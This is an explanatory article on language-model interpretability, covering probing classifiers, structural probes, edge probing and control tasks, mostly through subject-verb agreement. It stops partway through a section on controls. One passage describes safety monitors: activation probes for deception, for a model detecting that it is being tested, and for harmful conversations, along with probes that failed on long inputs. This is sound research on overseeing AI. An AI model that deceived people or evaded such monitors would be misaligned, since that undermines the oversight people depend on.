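# Interpretability of language models in natural language processing research, and its relation to mechanistic interpretability

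## Two research communities studying the same language models

Interpretability research on language models studies what happens inside the neural networks that process and generate text. Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each word that might come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models. Engineers design the network and its training, but training sets the network's internal numbers. There can be billions of these, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they can read every internal value of a network exactly and change any of them.

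Two groups of researchers study the interpretability of language models. The older one belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and is centred on the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, on analysing neural networks for language, in 2018, and in 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. Also in 2020, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image-recognition networks. In 2021 researchers extended that work to language models, and a second community, with close ties to AI safety, formed around it. These dates come from *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), which calls the first group's work NLP interpretability and uses "mechanistic interpretability", in one of its several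 senses, for the second's.

### What a language model computes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, *Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, which the network's layers change in turn. The token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model still widely used in research, has 48 layers, and each hidden state has 1,600 numbers.

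Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer layer has two parts, an attention module and a feed-forward module (also called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the computation of layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

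Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it to what was already there, so the state after $L$ layers is a sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\right).$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its additive form is a great convenience, because it lets them ask how much any one component contributed to the total. (The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes the additive picture an approximation.)

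The attention module is the only part that moves information from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel; GPT-3 has 96 in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in all. A head computes three smaller vectors from each token's hidden state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of token $t$ with the keys of the tokens up to and including $t$, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

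$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}.$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that converts the average back to the size of a hidden state. A large weight $A_{t,t'}$ means token $t'$ contributes heavily to the update at token $t$.

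The feed-forward module works on each token separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where the $W$s and $b$s are learned and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, which in the original design sets negative values to zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ are the layer's neurons, though many papers also call a single entry of a hidden state a neuron or a unit.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides by their total. The total is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them. For the words "are" and "is", with logits $z$,

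$$\log \frac{P(\text{are})}{P(\text{is})} = z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}}.$$

In the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys". But the model computes its logits from the hidden state at "cabinet", the last token. The information that "keys" is plural therefore has to reach that position, and only attention heads can move it there. Interpretability researchers try to find out things like which heads do this, at which layer, and in what form the information arrives.

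### Behavioural, correlational and causal evidence

Both communities ask what a model represents and which of its representations it uses. A model can represent information without using it. For example, the hidden state at "cabinet" might encode in readable form that the subject is plural, while the logits for "are" and "is" depend on something else.

Behavioural evidence comes from inputs and outputs alone. For example, a researcher feeds in "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". This kind of test takes little compute and scales to millions of sentences, but it doesn't examine the inside of the model.

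Correlational evidence comes from reading a model's internal values without changing them. For example, a researcher might train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the hidden state just before the verb whether the subject was singular or plural. If the probe predicts this accurately across many sentences, the hidden state carries information about grammatical number, but this result does not show whether later layers use it.

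To get causal evidence, the researcher has to intervene by altering the hidden state to resemble the one for a singular subject, running the rest of the computation, and checking whether the model's preference moves from "are" to "is". If it does, the altered values matter for the output. Barez and colleagues accept only interventions as a basis for causal claims, but they warn that changing a behaviour this way falls well short of identifying the mechanism behind it, since other components may also contribute and go unnoticed.

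### Minimal pairs

Most behavioural tests of grammar use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property under study, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Because the rest of the sentence is the same, a rare noun or an odd topic affects both sentences. The best-known collection, BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), contains 1,000 pairs for each of 67 types of contrast in English.

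Researchers who intervene on models also use pairs, but they vary the input and stop before the main verb. *Beyond Patching* (2026) pairs "These students who loved the Borgias" with "This student who loved the Borgias". The correct main verb is plural after the first fragment and singular after the second. Any difference between the two runs inside the model must come from the number of the subject and its determiner, so the pair is a good starting point for locating where the model handles number.

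Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. As Millière recounts, Dentella and colleagues did this in 2023 with versions of GPT-3 and found low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". Hu and colleagues then took the same sentences, compared probabilities within minimal pairs, and found performance at or near ceiling on most phenomena. To answer a direct question, a model must be sensitive to grammar, apply the concept of grammaticality correctly and put its answer into words.

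*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes the main objection to probability comparisons. Ungrammatical strings are also unlikely, so a model trained to predict likely text may favour the right member of a pair for reasons that have little to do with grammar. Word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge all influence the probability of a string, and a minimal pair holds only some of them constant. This is a serious objection to treating a high score as proof of grammatical knowledge in the human sense. It matters much less when researchers use pairs to trace which internal parts of a model affect its choice of verb, because this only requires the behaviour to be reliable.

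### Subject-verb agreement as a test case

In 2016 the leading neural networks for language were still recurrent, especially the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal state, which has to hold everything it retains about earlier words. It has no built-in representation of phrases or clauses. English subject-verb agreement seems to require one, because the verb agrees with the head of the subject even when other nouns come between them. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested how well an LSTM could learn this agreement.

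They searched Wikipedia for sentences with present-tense verbs and turned them into about 1.35 million problems. In each, the network saw the words before the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet", and had to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The network had only 50 hidden units and was trained on about 121,500 of the problems, with the correct answers supplied. They used about 1.21 million for testing, so that the test would include enough of the rare constructions that are most informative.

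The network got only 0.83% of the test problems wrong overall, but its error rate varied with what stood between the subject and the verb. A noun there with the opposite number from the subject, such as "cabinet" after "keys", is called an agreement attractor. Attractors sometimes cause people to make mistakes too.

| Last noun between subject and verb | Errors, singular subject | Errors, plural subject |
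|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1% |
| Same number as the subject | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Opposite number (attractor) | 6.5% | 5.4% |

With four attractors in a row, the error rate rose to 17.6%. These error rates are low compared with those of simple rules. Making the verb agree with the most recent noun would fail on every sentence in the bottom row, and always answering "singular" would be wrong for 32% of the whole corpus.

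The results above come from a network trained explicitly to predict number. Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM as an ordinary language model, only to predict the next word, and compared the probabilities it gave to the singular and plural forms of the verb. Its error rate was 6.78% overall and 32.6% on a sample of sentences with one attractor. A Google language model with almost 2,000 times as many parameters did little better on that sample, at 28.5%. The researchers concluded that learning to predict words is not enough to learn agreement.

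Two papers in 2018 contradicted that conclusion. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, ran the same test and found that LSTM language models learn such dependencies if they have enough capacity. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, found that recurrent language models handle long-distance agreement reliably in four languages, even in grammatical nonsense, where meaning offers no help. Current transformers handle ordinary agreement well, though attractors still affect them. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), a plural attractor after a singular subject made the incorrect plural verb less surprising by an estimated 2.4 bits, or about five times as probable.

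### What the error rates leave open

A model can score well on a random sample of agreement problems with hardly any grasp of sentence structure, because most sentences are short and simple. Linzen and colleagues trained a second network that saw only the common nouns before the verb, in order, and it still got about 95% of the problems right. It got 46.4% wrong when the sentences contained attractors. A model that handles attractors correctly can't just be making the verb agree with the nearest noun, but it could be using the first noun, which gives the right answer for "The keys to the cabinet". Ruling that out requires fragments like "The toys that the boy", where the next verb goes with the second noun. The full LSTM made only three errors on 40 fragments of this type.

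Each further test removes a candidate rule, but only one that somebody thought to test for. With a single attractor, the LSTM was wrong in 3.2% of cases without a relative clause, 9.9% where a word such as "that" introduced one, and 25% where no such word did ("The landmarks this article lists here are"). These errors suggest that the network relied heavily on small function words as signs of structure. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about more recent language models, whose uneven performance on hard agreement sentences may mean that they follow specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general rule. Outputs alone cannot establish this, because two models with identical outputs can compute them in quite different ways.

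Failures are hard to interpret too. Millière describes a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which GPT-2 XL handled short nested clauses almost perfectly but did worse than chance when the inner clause was three words longer, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". They took this as a fundamental limit of transformers. Lampinen pointed out that the human subjects had received training and feedback, while the networks had received none. When he gave another model, Chinchilla, a few example sentences before each test item, it did better than the humans on even the hardest conditions. Chinchilla is a different and much larger model, so this does not show that GPT-2 XL had the ability all along, but it does show how much conclusions about ability can depend on how the test is given.

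Linzen and colleagues also took a first look at the 50 hidden units of the number-prediction LSTM, following them word by word through fragments such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". One unit tracked the number of "toys" throughout the phrase with "of". At "that" it reset and then tracked the number of "boy", as the grammar requires. In a longer fragment, the same unit gradually lost the distinction between singular and plural, and the network's prediction also went wrong. These observations don't establish that this unit caused the predictions, because the researchers did not alter its value and several other units carried related information. One of these kept track of the main subject's number throughout, and another followed the most recent noun.

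## Probing: what can be read from hidden states

Linzen and colleagues examined the 50 units of their LSTM one at a time. This approach is impractical for a model the size of GPT-2 XL, and it can miss information spread thinly over many units. A probe uses the whole hidden state at once, and its accuracy on new text shows how easily a property can be read from that layer.

### The steps of a probing experiment

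*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method in a notation that other researchers still use. A model $f$ maps a text $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, and $f_l(x)$ is the hidden state it computes at layer $l$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to $\hat{z}$, a prediction of the property $z$.

Suppose $z$ is the grammatical number of the subject. The researcher first needs a probing dataset, $\mathcal{D}_P = \{x^{(i)}, z^{(i)}\}$, such as a few thousand fragments like "The keys to the cabinet", each labelled singular or plural. The labels can come from human annotators or, in this case, from the verb that followed in the original text. The researcher then freezes the model's weights. Otherwise, training the probe might put information about number into the hidden states, and the experiment is meant to test whether it was already there.

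Next, the researcher runs every fragment through the model and saves the hidden state of the last token at each layer. For GPT-2 XL, this gives 48 vectors of 1,600 numbers for each fragment. A separate probe is then trained for each layer, usually something as simple as logistic regression:

$$P(z = \text{plural} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot f_l(x) + b)}}.$$

The probe learns one weight for each of the 1,600 numbers, plus the constant $b$. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe outputs "plural" when a hidden state lies far enough along it. This is called a linear probe. A more complex probe might be a small neural network with its own hidden layer.

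Finally, the researcher scores each probe on fragments held out from its training and compares the scores across layers. Belinkov writes the score as $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$ because it depends on all four terms, including $\mathcal{D}_O$, the data used to train the model itself. Interpreting the score also requires a baseline, since a probe that always predicted "singular" would be right for 68% of the corpus of Linzen and colleagues.

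There is also a way to put the result in terms of information. The mutual information between the property and the hidden state is

$$I(z; h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h),$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about $z$ before seeing the hidden state $h$ and $H(z \mid h)$ is what remains afterwards. A probe's average log loss can't be lower than $H(z \mid h)$, apart from sampling error, so it gives a lower bound on the information. If half of the subjects are plural, $H(z)$ is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the hidden state carries at least 0.8 bits about number. A probe with a loss of 1 bit shows nothing either way, because a better probe might have succeeded.

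### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces probing in NLP to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers on static word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word the same vector in every context, to find out which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors contained. At the time, researchers mostly judged embeddings by whether using them improved an application.

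In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight extended probing to the hidden states of a neural translation system. Older translation systems had explicit components for syntax, while the neural one learned to translate without them. They asked what syntax it had learned, and how much. Adi and colleagues (2017) and Conneau and colleagues (2018) then probed vectors representing whole sentences for simple properties like sentence length, tense and parse tree depth.

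Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for computer vision in 2016. They trained linear classifiers on successive layers of image-recognition networks to predict the image's category, which the networks were also trained to do. In NLP, probes usually predicted a property that the model had not been trained to predict, so their success was more surprising.

By 2019 this work had produced what Barez and colleagues call a rich catalogue of the information present in hidden states, but it was less clear what the probes' scores meant. Some papers took a high score as a sign of a representation's quality, and others as a sign of how readable or extractable a property was. Belinkov complains that they often left these terms undefined. Low scores were also hard to interpret. Adi and colleagues concluded from a low score that a property was not encoded, then added that it might just not be encoded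 in a useful way.

### Parse trees as distances

Most early probes predicted a single label for a word or a sentence. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether hidden states contain the whole syntactic structure of a sentence.

They used dependency trees, which connect each word to the word it depends on. In the sentence "Keys near water rust", the main verb "rust" is the root, "keys" depends on "rust", "near" depends on "keys", and "water" depends on "near". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of connections on the path between them, which can be quite different from their distance in the sentence.

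| Pair | Distance in the sentence | Distance in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| keys, near | 1 | 1 |
| near, water | 1 | 1 |
| water, rust | 1 | 3 |
| keys, water | 2 | 2 |
| near, rust | 2 | 2 |
| keys, rust | 3 | 1 |

The verb agrees with "keys", which is three words away in the sentence but next to it in the tree. The attractor "water" is next to the verb in the sentence but farther away in the tree. Anyone who knows all the tree distances can rebuild the tree by connecting every pair of words at distance 1.

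Hewitt and Manning tested whether these distances are present in the geometry of the hidden states. They did not expect the plain distance between two hidden states to match, since hidden states also have to carry meaning, position and much else. Their probe is therefore a matrix $B$ that picks out part of the space. It predicts the tree distance between words $i$ and $j$ as

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\mathsf T}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big),$$

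which is the squared length of the difference between the two hidden states after multiplication by $B$.

To see how this works, imagine a model whose hidden states have only four numbers. The first three happen to encode syntax and the fourth encodes something else. A suitable $B$ keeps the first three and drops the fourth:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

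| Word | Hidden state $h$ | $Bh$ |
|---|---|---|
| keys | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| near | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| water | (1, 1, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 1) |
| rust | (0, 0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0) |

Before the transformation, the squared distance from "rust" to "keys" is $1^2 + 4^2 = 17$ and to "water" is $1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 = 3$, so the verb looks much closer to the wrong noun. After the transformation, the two squared distances are 1 and 3, which match the distances in the tree, and the other four pairs also match. In this example, each connection in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to the others, so squared distances add up along a path, by the Pythagorean theorem. Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they consistently worked better than unsquared ones.

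With one sentence and invented numbers it's easy to find a $B$ that works. A real probe has to use the same $B$ for every sentence. The researchers trained it on sentences that linguists had already parsed, minimising

$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|,$$

where $d_T$ is the true tree distance and $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. They then applied it to new sentences and connected the words of each into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance. A second probe predicted how deep each word is in the tree from the squared length of $Bh$. In the example these lengths are 0 for "rust", 1 for "keys", 2 for "near" and 3 for "water", which makes "rust" the root and gives every connection its direction.

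They tested two models from 2018, ELMo and BERT. ELMo is built from LSTMs. BERT is a transformer that Google released in a 12-layer version (BERT-base) and a 24-layer version (BERT-large). It was trained to fill in missing words, so unlike GPT-style models, it uses the words on both sides of each token. The first four rows of the table below are baselines.

| What the probe was given | Connections correct | Root correct |
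|---|---|---|
| Each word simply connected to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| The same, passed through an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

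The most informative comparison is with the untrained LSTM layer, which has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer. The probe did 17 percentage points worse on it, and a probe that could learn to parse by itself from any reasonable input would not show such a gap. Syntax also took up few dimensions. BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024, but letting $B$ keep more than 64 or 128 did not improve the trees.

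This is good evidence that these models encode something close to a dependency tree in a simple geometric form, but it does not measure how much syntax other kinds of probe could extract. A conventional parser with equally few parameters recovers 11.1 percentage points more of the connections in English, although the structural probe does better on a metric based on distances. Hewitt and Manning expected more powerful probes to parse better, but they were testing a stricter hypothesis, that the distance between every pair of words in a sentence matches their distance in the dependency tree.

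Hewitt also tried the probe on subject-verb agreement in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article accompanying the paper. He added more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. With BERT-large, the probe still placed the subject and verb close together, even when he put the verb in the wrong form, though other parts of the trees were wrong. This was an illustration with a handful of sentences, and the task was easier than predicting the verb because BERT could see the verb.

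### Which layers encode what

The structural probe did best on layers somewhat past the middle of BERT. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) compared layers across several kinds of linguistic information to see whether they follow the order of older NLP software. Before neural networks became standard, that software typically analysed text in stages, each building on the last. It labelled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and then decided which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference).

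Their probes received the hidden states for one or two stretches of text and predicted a label. For semantic roles, for example, the two stretches would be a verb and a noun phrase, and the label would be the role of the noun phrase. This design is called edge probing. To compare tasks, they trained a series of probes for each one. The first could use only layer 0, the word vectors that enter the model. The next could use layers 0 and 1, and so on. If $\Delta^{(l)}$ is the improvement in score from adding layer $l$, the expected layer of a task in a model with $L$ layers is

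$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{layer}} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l \cdot \Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta^{(l)}}.$$

Suppose the score on a task rises by 8 points when the probe gains access to layer 1, by another 2 points at layer 2, and then stops rising. The expected layer is $(1 \times 8 + 2 \times 2)/10 = 1.2$. If the last 2 points came at layer 9 instead, the expected layer would be 2.6. The measure is an average position of the improvements, so it can fall well before the layer where a property is easiest to read.

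On average over many sentences, the tasks came out in the traditional order, with parts of speech first and coreference last. But Tenney and colleagues also found cases where BERT revised an earlier analysis. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes had identified "toronto" by layer 2 or 3 as the thing acted on. Its label changed from a place to an organisation, here a sports team, only between layers 3 and 7. A strict pipeline would have classified the name before assigning its role.

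Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) challenged the pipeline more strongly in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*. They repeated the experiment on BERT-base with seven tasks and confirmed the original results, but suspected that the ranking depended heavily on the distance between the words involved in each task. Names are usually short, while two mentions of the same person can be many words apart. If BERT needs more layers to combine words that are further apart, coreference will look like a late task even if the task itself doesn't require later layers.

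They therefore sorted the examples by context length, the number of tokens that the relevant words span. For four of the seven tasks, including coreference and dependency parsing, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples. Within every range of lengths, dependency parsing had a lower expected layer than name recognition, but it comes out higher if the parsing examples are all long and the names are all between 3 and 5 tokens. This is Simpson's paradox, where a comparison that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total because the subgroups are mixed in different proportions.

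By varying the mix of lengths for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks, though some of these require quite artificial datasets. Semantic roles and coreference always kept the same order, and the mix of lengths affected only the size of the gap between them, which ranged from notable to negligible. Even so, the results undermine the claim that the type of task alone determines the order, and they make any ranking of tasks hard to interpret unless the researchers have controlled for length.

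These studies all used BERT, which is small by current standards. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Echoes of BERT*, probed 25 models on eight English tasks, from BERT and GPT-2 to newer families such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. They found the same broad order, with syntax most available in early layers, meaning and names in the middle, and information about the wider discourse in later layers. Linear probes could read inflection, which includes the difference between singular and plural, at every layer, but the identity of the word itself became harder for them to read in deeper layers. A successful probe for number at some layer is therefore little evidence of where the model computes agreement.

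*Derivational Probing* (2025) examines syntax in more detail, though only in BERT. Small structures such as the subject noun phrase appeared in lower layers, and higher layers connected them to the main verb. The layer at which BERT assembled the larger structure was related to how well it handled subject-verb agreement. Because this method follows one tree as it forms, it comes closer to describing how a sentence is analysed than a ranking of tasks does.

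*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) also found linguistic patterns by layer in Gemma, Qwen and Llama, this time in the geometry of the vectors. It tested the pattern causally only in BERT, where early-layer "magnets" affected a syntactic task more than a semantic one, and late-layer magnets did the reverse. The newer models therefore share BERT's broad pattern, but the more detailed evidence and the causal evidence still come mostly from BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, finds the same imbalance in research on syntax generally, which has concentrated on BERT, English and easily tested phenomena like agreement.

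Researchers still use edge probing. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, inserted an extra network between the frozen model and the probe. An ordinary feed-forward network consistently raised the probing scores, while passing information along the connections of a parse tree without a feed-forward network often lowered them. The hidden states were the same throughout, so probing scores also depend on how those states are processed after they leave the model.

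### Board positions, true statements and monitors

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability and AI safety used the same procedure to look for very different properties. In one of the best-known examples, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model saw only the names of squares, not the board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. To test whether it kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to predict from its hidden states whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got about 20% of the squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. This suggests that the hidden states represented the board in a form that a linear probe couldn't read accurately.

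Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) solved the problem by changing the labels, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, which appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and with these labels linear probes were highly accurate. To see why this makes such a difference, write $m = 1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $m = -1$ for one that belongs to the opponent. Write $t = 1$ when black is about to move and $t = -1$ when white is. The colour of the disc is then

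$$c = m \cdot t,$$

with $c = 1$ for black and $c = -1$ for white. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives the right colour in all four cases, so a linear probe that has only these two values to work with must fail. A probe with a hidden layer can learn the product. The original linear probes had failed because the researchers thought of the board in terms of black and white, and the model apparently didn't. Linguistic probes face the same risk whenever their labels come from a grammatical theory.

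Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, probed Llama 2 models for whether a statement was true. They used short, uncontroversial statements, for example about which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. Their simplest probe needs hardly any training. It takes the average hidden state of the true statements, subtracts the average of the false ones, and uses the difference as its direction:

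$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

Probes trained on one topic often worked on others, which suggests that they detected something more general than facts about cities. They might still have been detecting how probable a sentence was as text, a concern that also applies to minimal pairs. Marks and Tegmark therefore included negated statements, among which the true ones tended to be less probable, so probability is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out that the probes detect what people commonly believe, since common belief and truth almost always coincide in statements this simple.

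Safety researchers also want to use probes to catch dangerous behaviour while a model is running. The programme of a 2025 interpretability workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, included probes for deception, for arithmetic errors and for whether a model can detect that it is being tested. Another paper at the workshop, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* by McKenzie, Blandfort and colleagues, trained probes to recognise conversations that might lead to serious harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Probes need so little computation because the monitored model has already computed the hidden states. For a hidden state of 1,600 numbers, a linear probe needs only 1,600 multiplications.

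These studies use much the same procedure as the 2016 work on probing translation systems. Researchers run labelled examples through a frozen model and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the hidden states. But labels have become harder to get. Linguists can annotate a sentence for syntax, but to collect examples of deception, researchers usually have to instruct a model to lie or put it in a situation where lying is advantageous. The probe may then learn to recognise the instruction or the situation rather than deception itself.

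Monitoring also has a different purpose from linguistic probing. A linguist who finds grammatical number in a hidden state wants to know whether the model uses it to choose the verb form. Someone running a monitor doesn't need to know whether the model uses what the probe detects, as long as the probe keeps working on conversations unlike those it was trained on. This is hard to achieve. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes for misuse of Google's models performed poorly when inputs went from short to long, so they had to design new kinds of probe.

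## Controls: when a probe's success is evidence about the model

Suppose a probe reads the part of speech of each word from a model's hidden states with 97% accuracy. The model may have learned parts of speech in training, but the probe may instead have learned the task itself from thousands of labelled examples. Many words have only one common part of speech, so memorizing it for each word may be enough to do well on the dataset. The hidden states may also give the probe little more than the words of the sentence. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe got 59.8% of the syntactic connections between words right on an untrained LSTM layer, which can't have learned any syntax. Accuracy therefore needs a baseline, and researchers have disagreed since 2018 about what it should be.

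### Untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained LSTMs with an untrained LSTM that had random weights. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted either a word's part of speech (45 possible tags) or its supertag, a finer label with 1,327 possible values that describes how the word combines with the words around it. They also scored a method that uses no network and gives each word its most common tag in the training data.

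They trained the probes on all of the labelled sentences, then on 10% of them, then on 1%. Of the trained models, the best was always a bidirectional language model, which combines one LSTM that reads forwards with another that reads backwards.

| Task | Probe's training data | Best trained model | Untrained LSTM, layer 1 | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
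| Part of speech | 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |
| Supertag | 100% | 93.1% | 85.4% | 71.6% |
| Supertag | 10% | 90.1% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Supertag | 1% | 83.9% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

When the probe is trained on all the data, training the LSTM on text adds only about 3 percentage points to the part-of-speech score. An untrained LSTM does this well because, even with random weights, two different strings of words almost always produce different hidden states. A large probe with enough examples can therefore memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. With 1% of the data, the probe is trained on too few combinations, and the untrained LSTM scores below the method with no network.

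Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify neighbouring words from a single hidden state. The probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one. Memorising was therefore harder with the trained models, yet probes on them still tagged words more accurately, which is good evidence that the trained models' hidden states reflect grammatical categories.

Part-of-speech probes did better on the first layer than on the second in both the trained LSTM and the untrained baseline, so the lower layer's advantage may come from the architecture rather than from what the model learned.

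Training the LSTM raises the probe's accuracy by 3 points or 20 points, depending on how much data the probe is trained on. No particular amount is correct, so the size of the effect remains an open question.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained model and randomised the labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word, whatever its context. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies. The control tags below are invented.

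| | the | keys | near | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | plural noun | preposition | determiner | singular noun |
| Control tag | adverb | number | verb | adverb | preposition |

Nothing about English connects "keys" with the tag for numbers. To get it right, the probe has to work out from the hidden state that the word is "keys" and remember the tag for it. For words that never occurred in its training data, it can only guess. If a probe does well on this task, it has a large capacity for memorising, and some of its success with real tags may come from the same source. Hewitt and Liang measure this with selectivity:

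$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control tags, so its selectivity was $97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0$. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
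| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probes gain 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the control task. This shows that they could have memorised the real tags, though not that they did, and an experimenter who reports 97.3% accuracy from such a probe can't easily rule out memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and more than tripled selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off some values during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

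Selectivity is a poor guide on its own. Hewitt and Liang also probed for syntax, asking which word each word depends on. The control task randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed rule: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7. Its extra 3.3 points on real syntax might come from memorisation or from information that a bilinear probe can't read. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge this, and suggest that researchers sometimes use the more complex probe and tune it for selectivity.

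Control tasks are most useful for comparing layers. Here are results for the linear part-of-speech probe on an untrained LSTM layer and ELMo's two trained layers, with control accuracy calculated from the other two columns.

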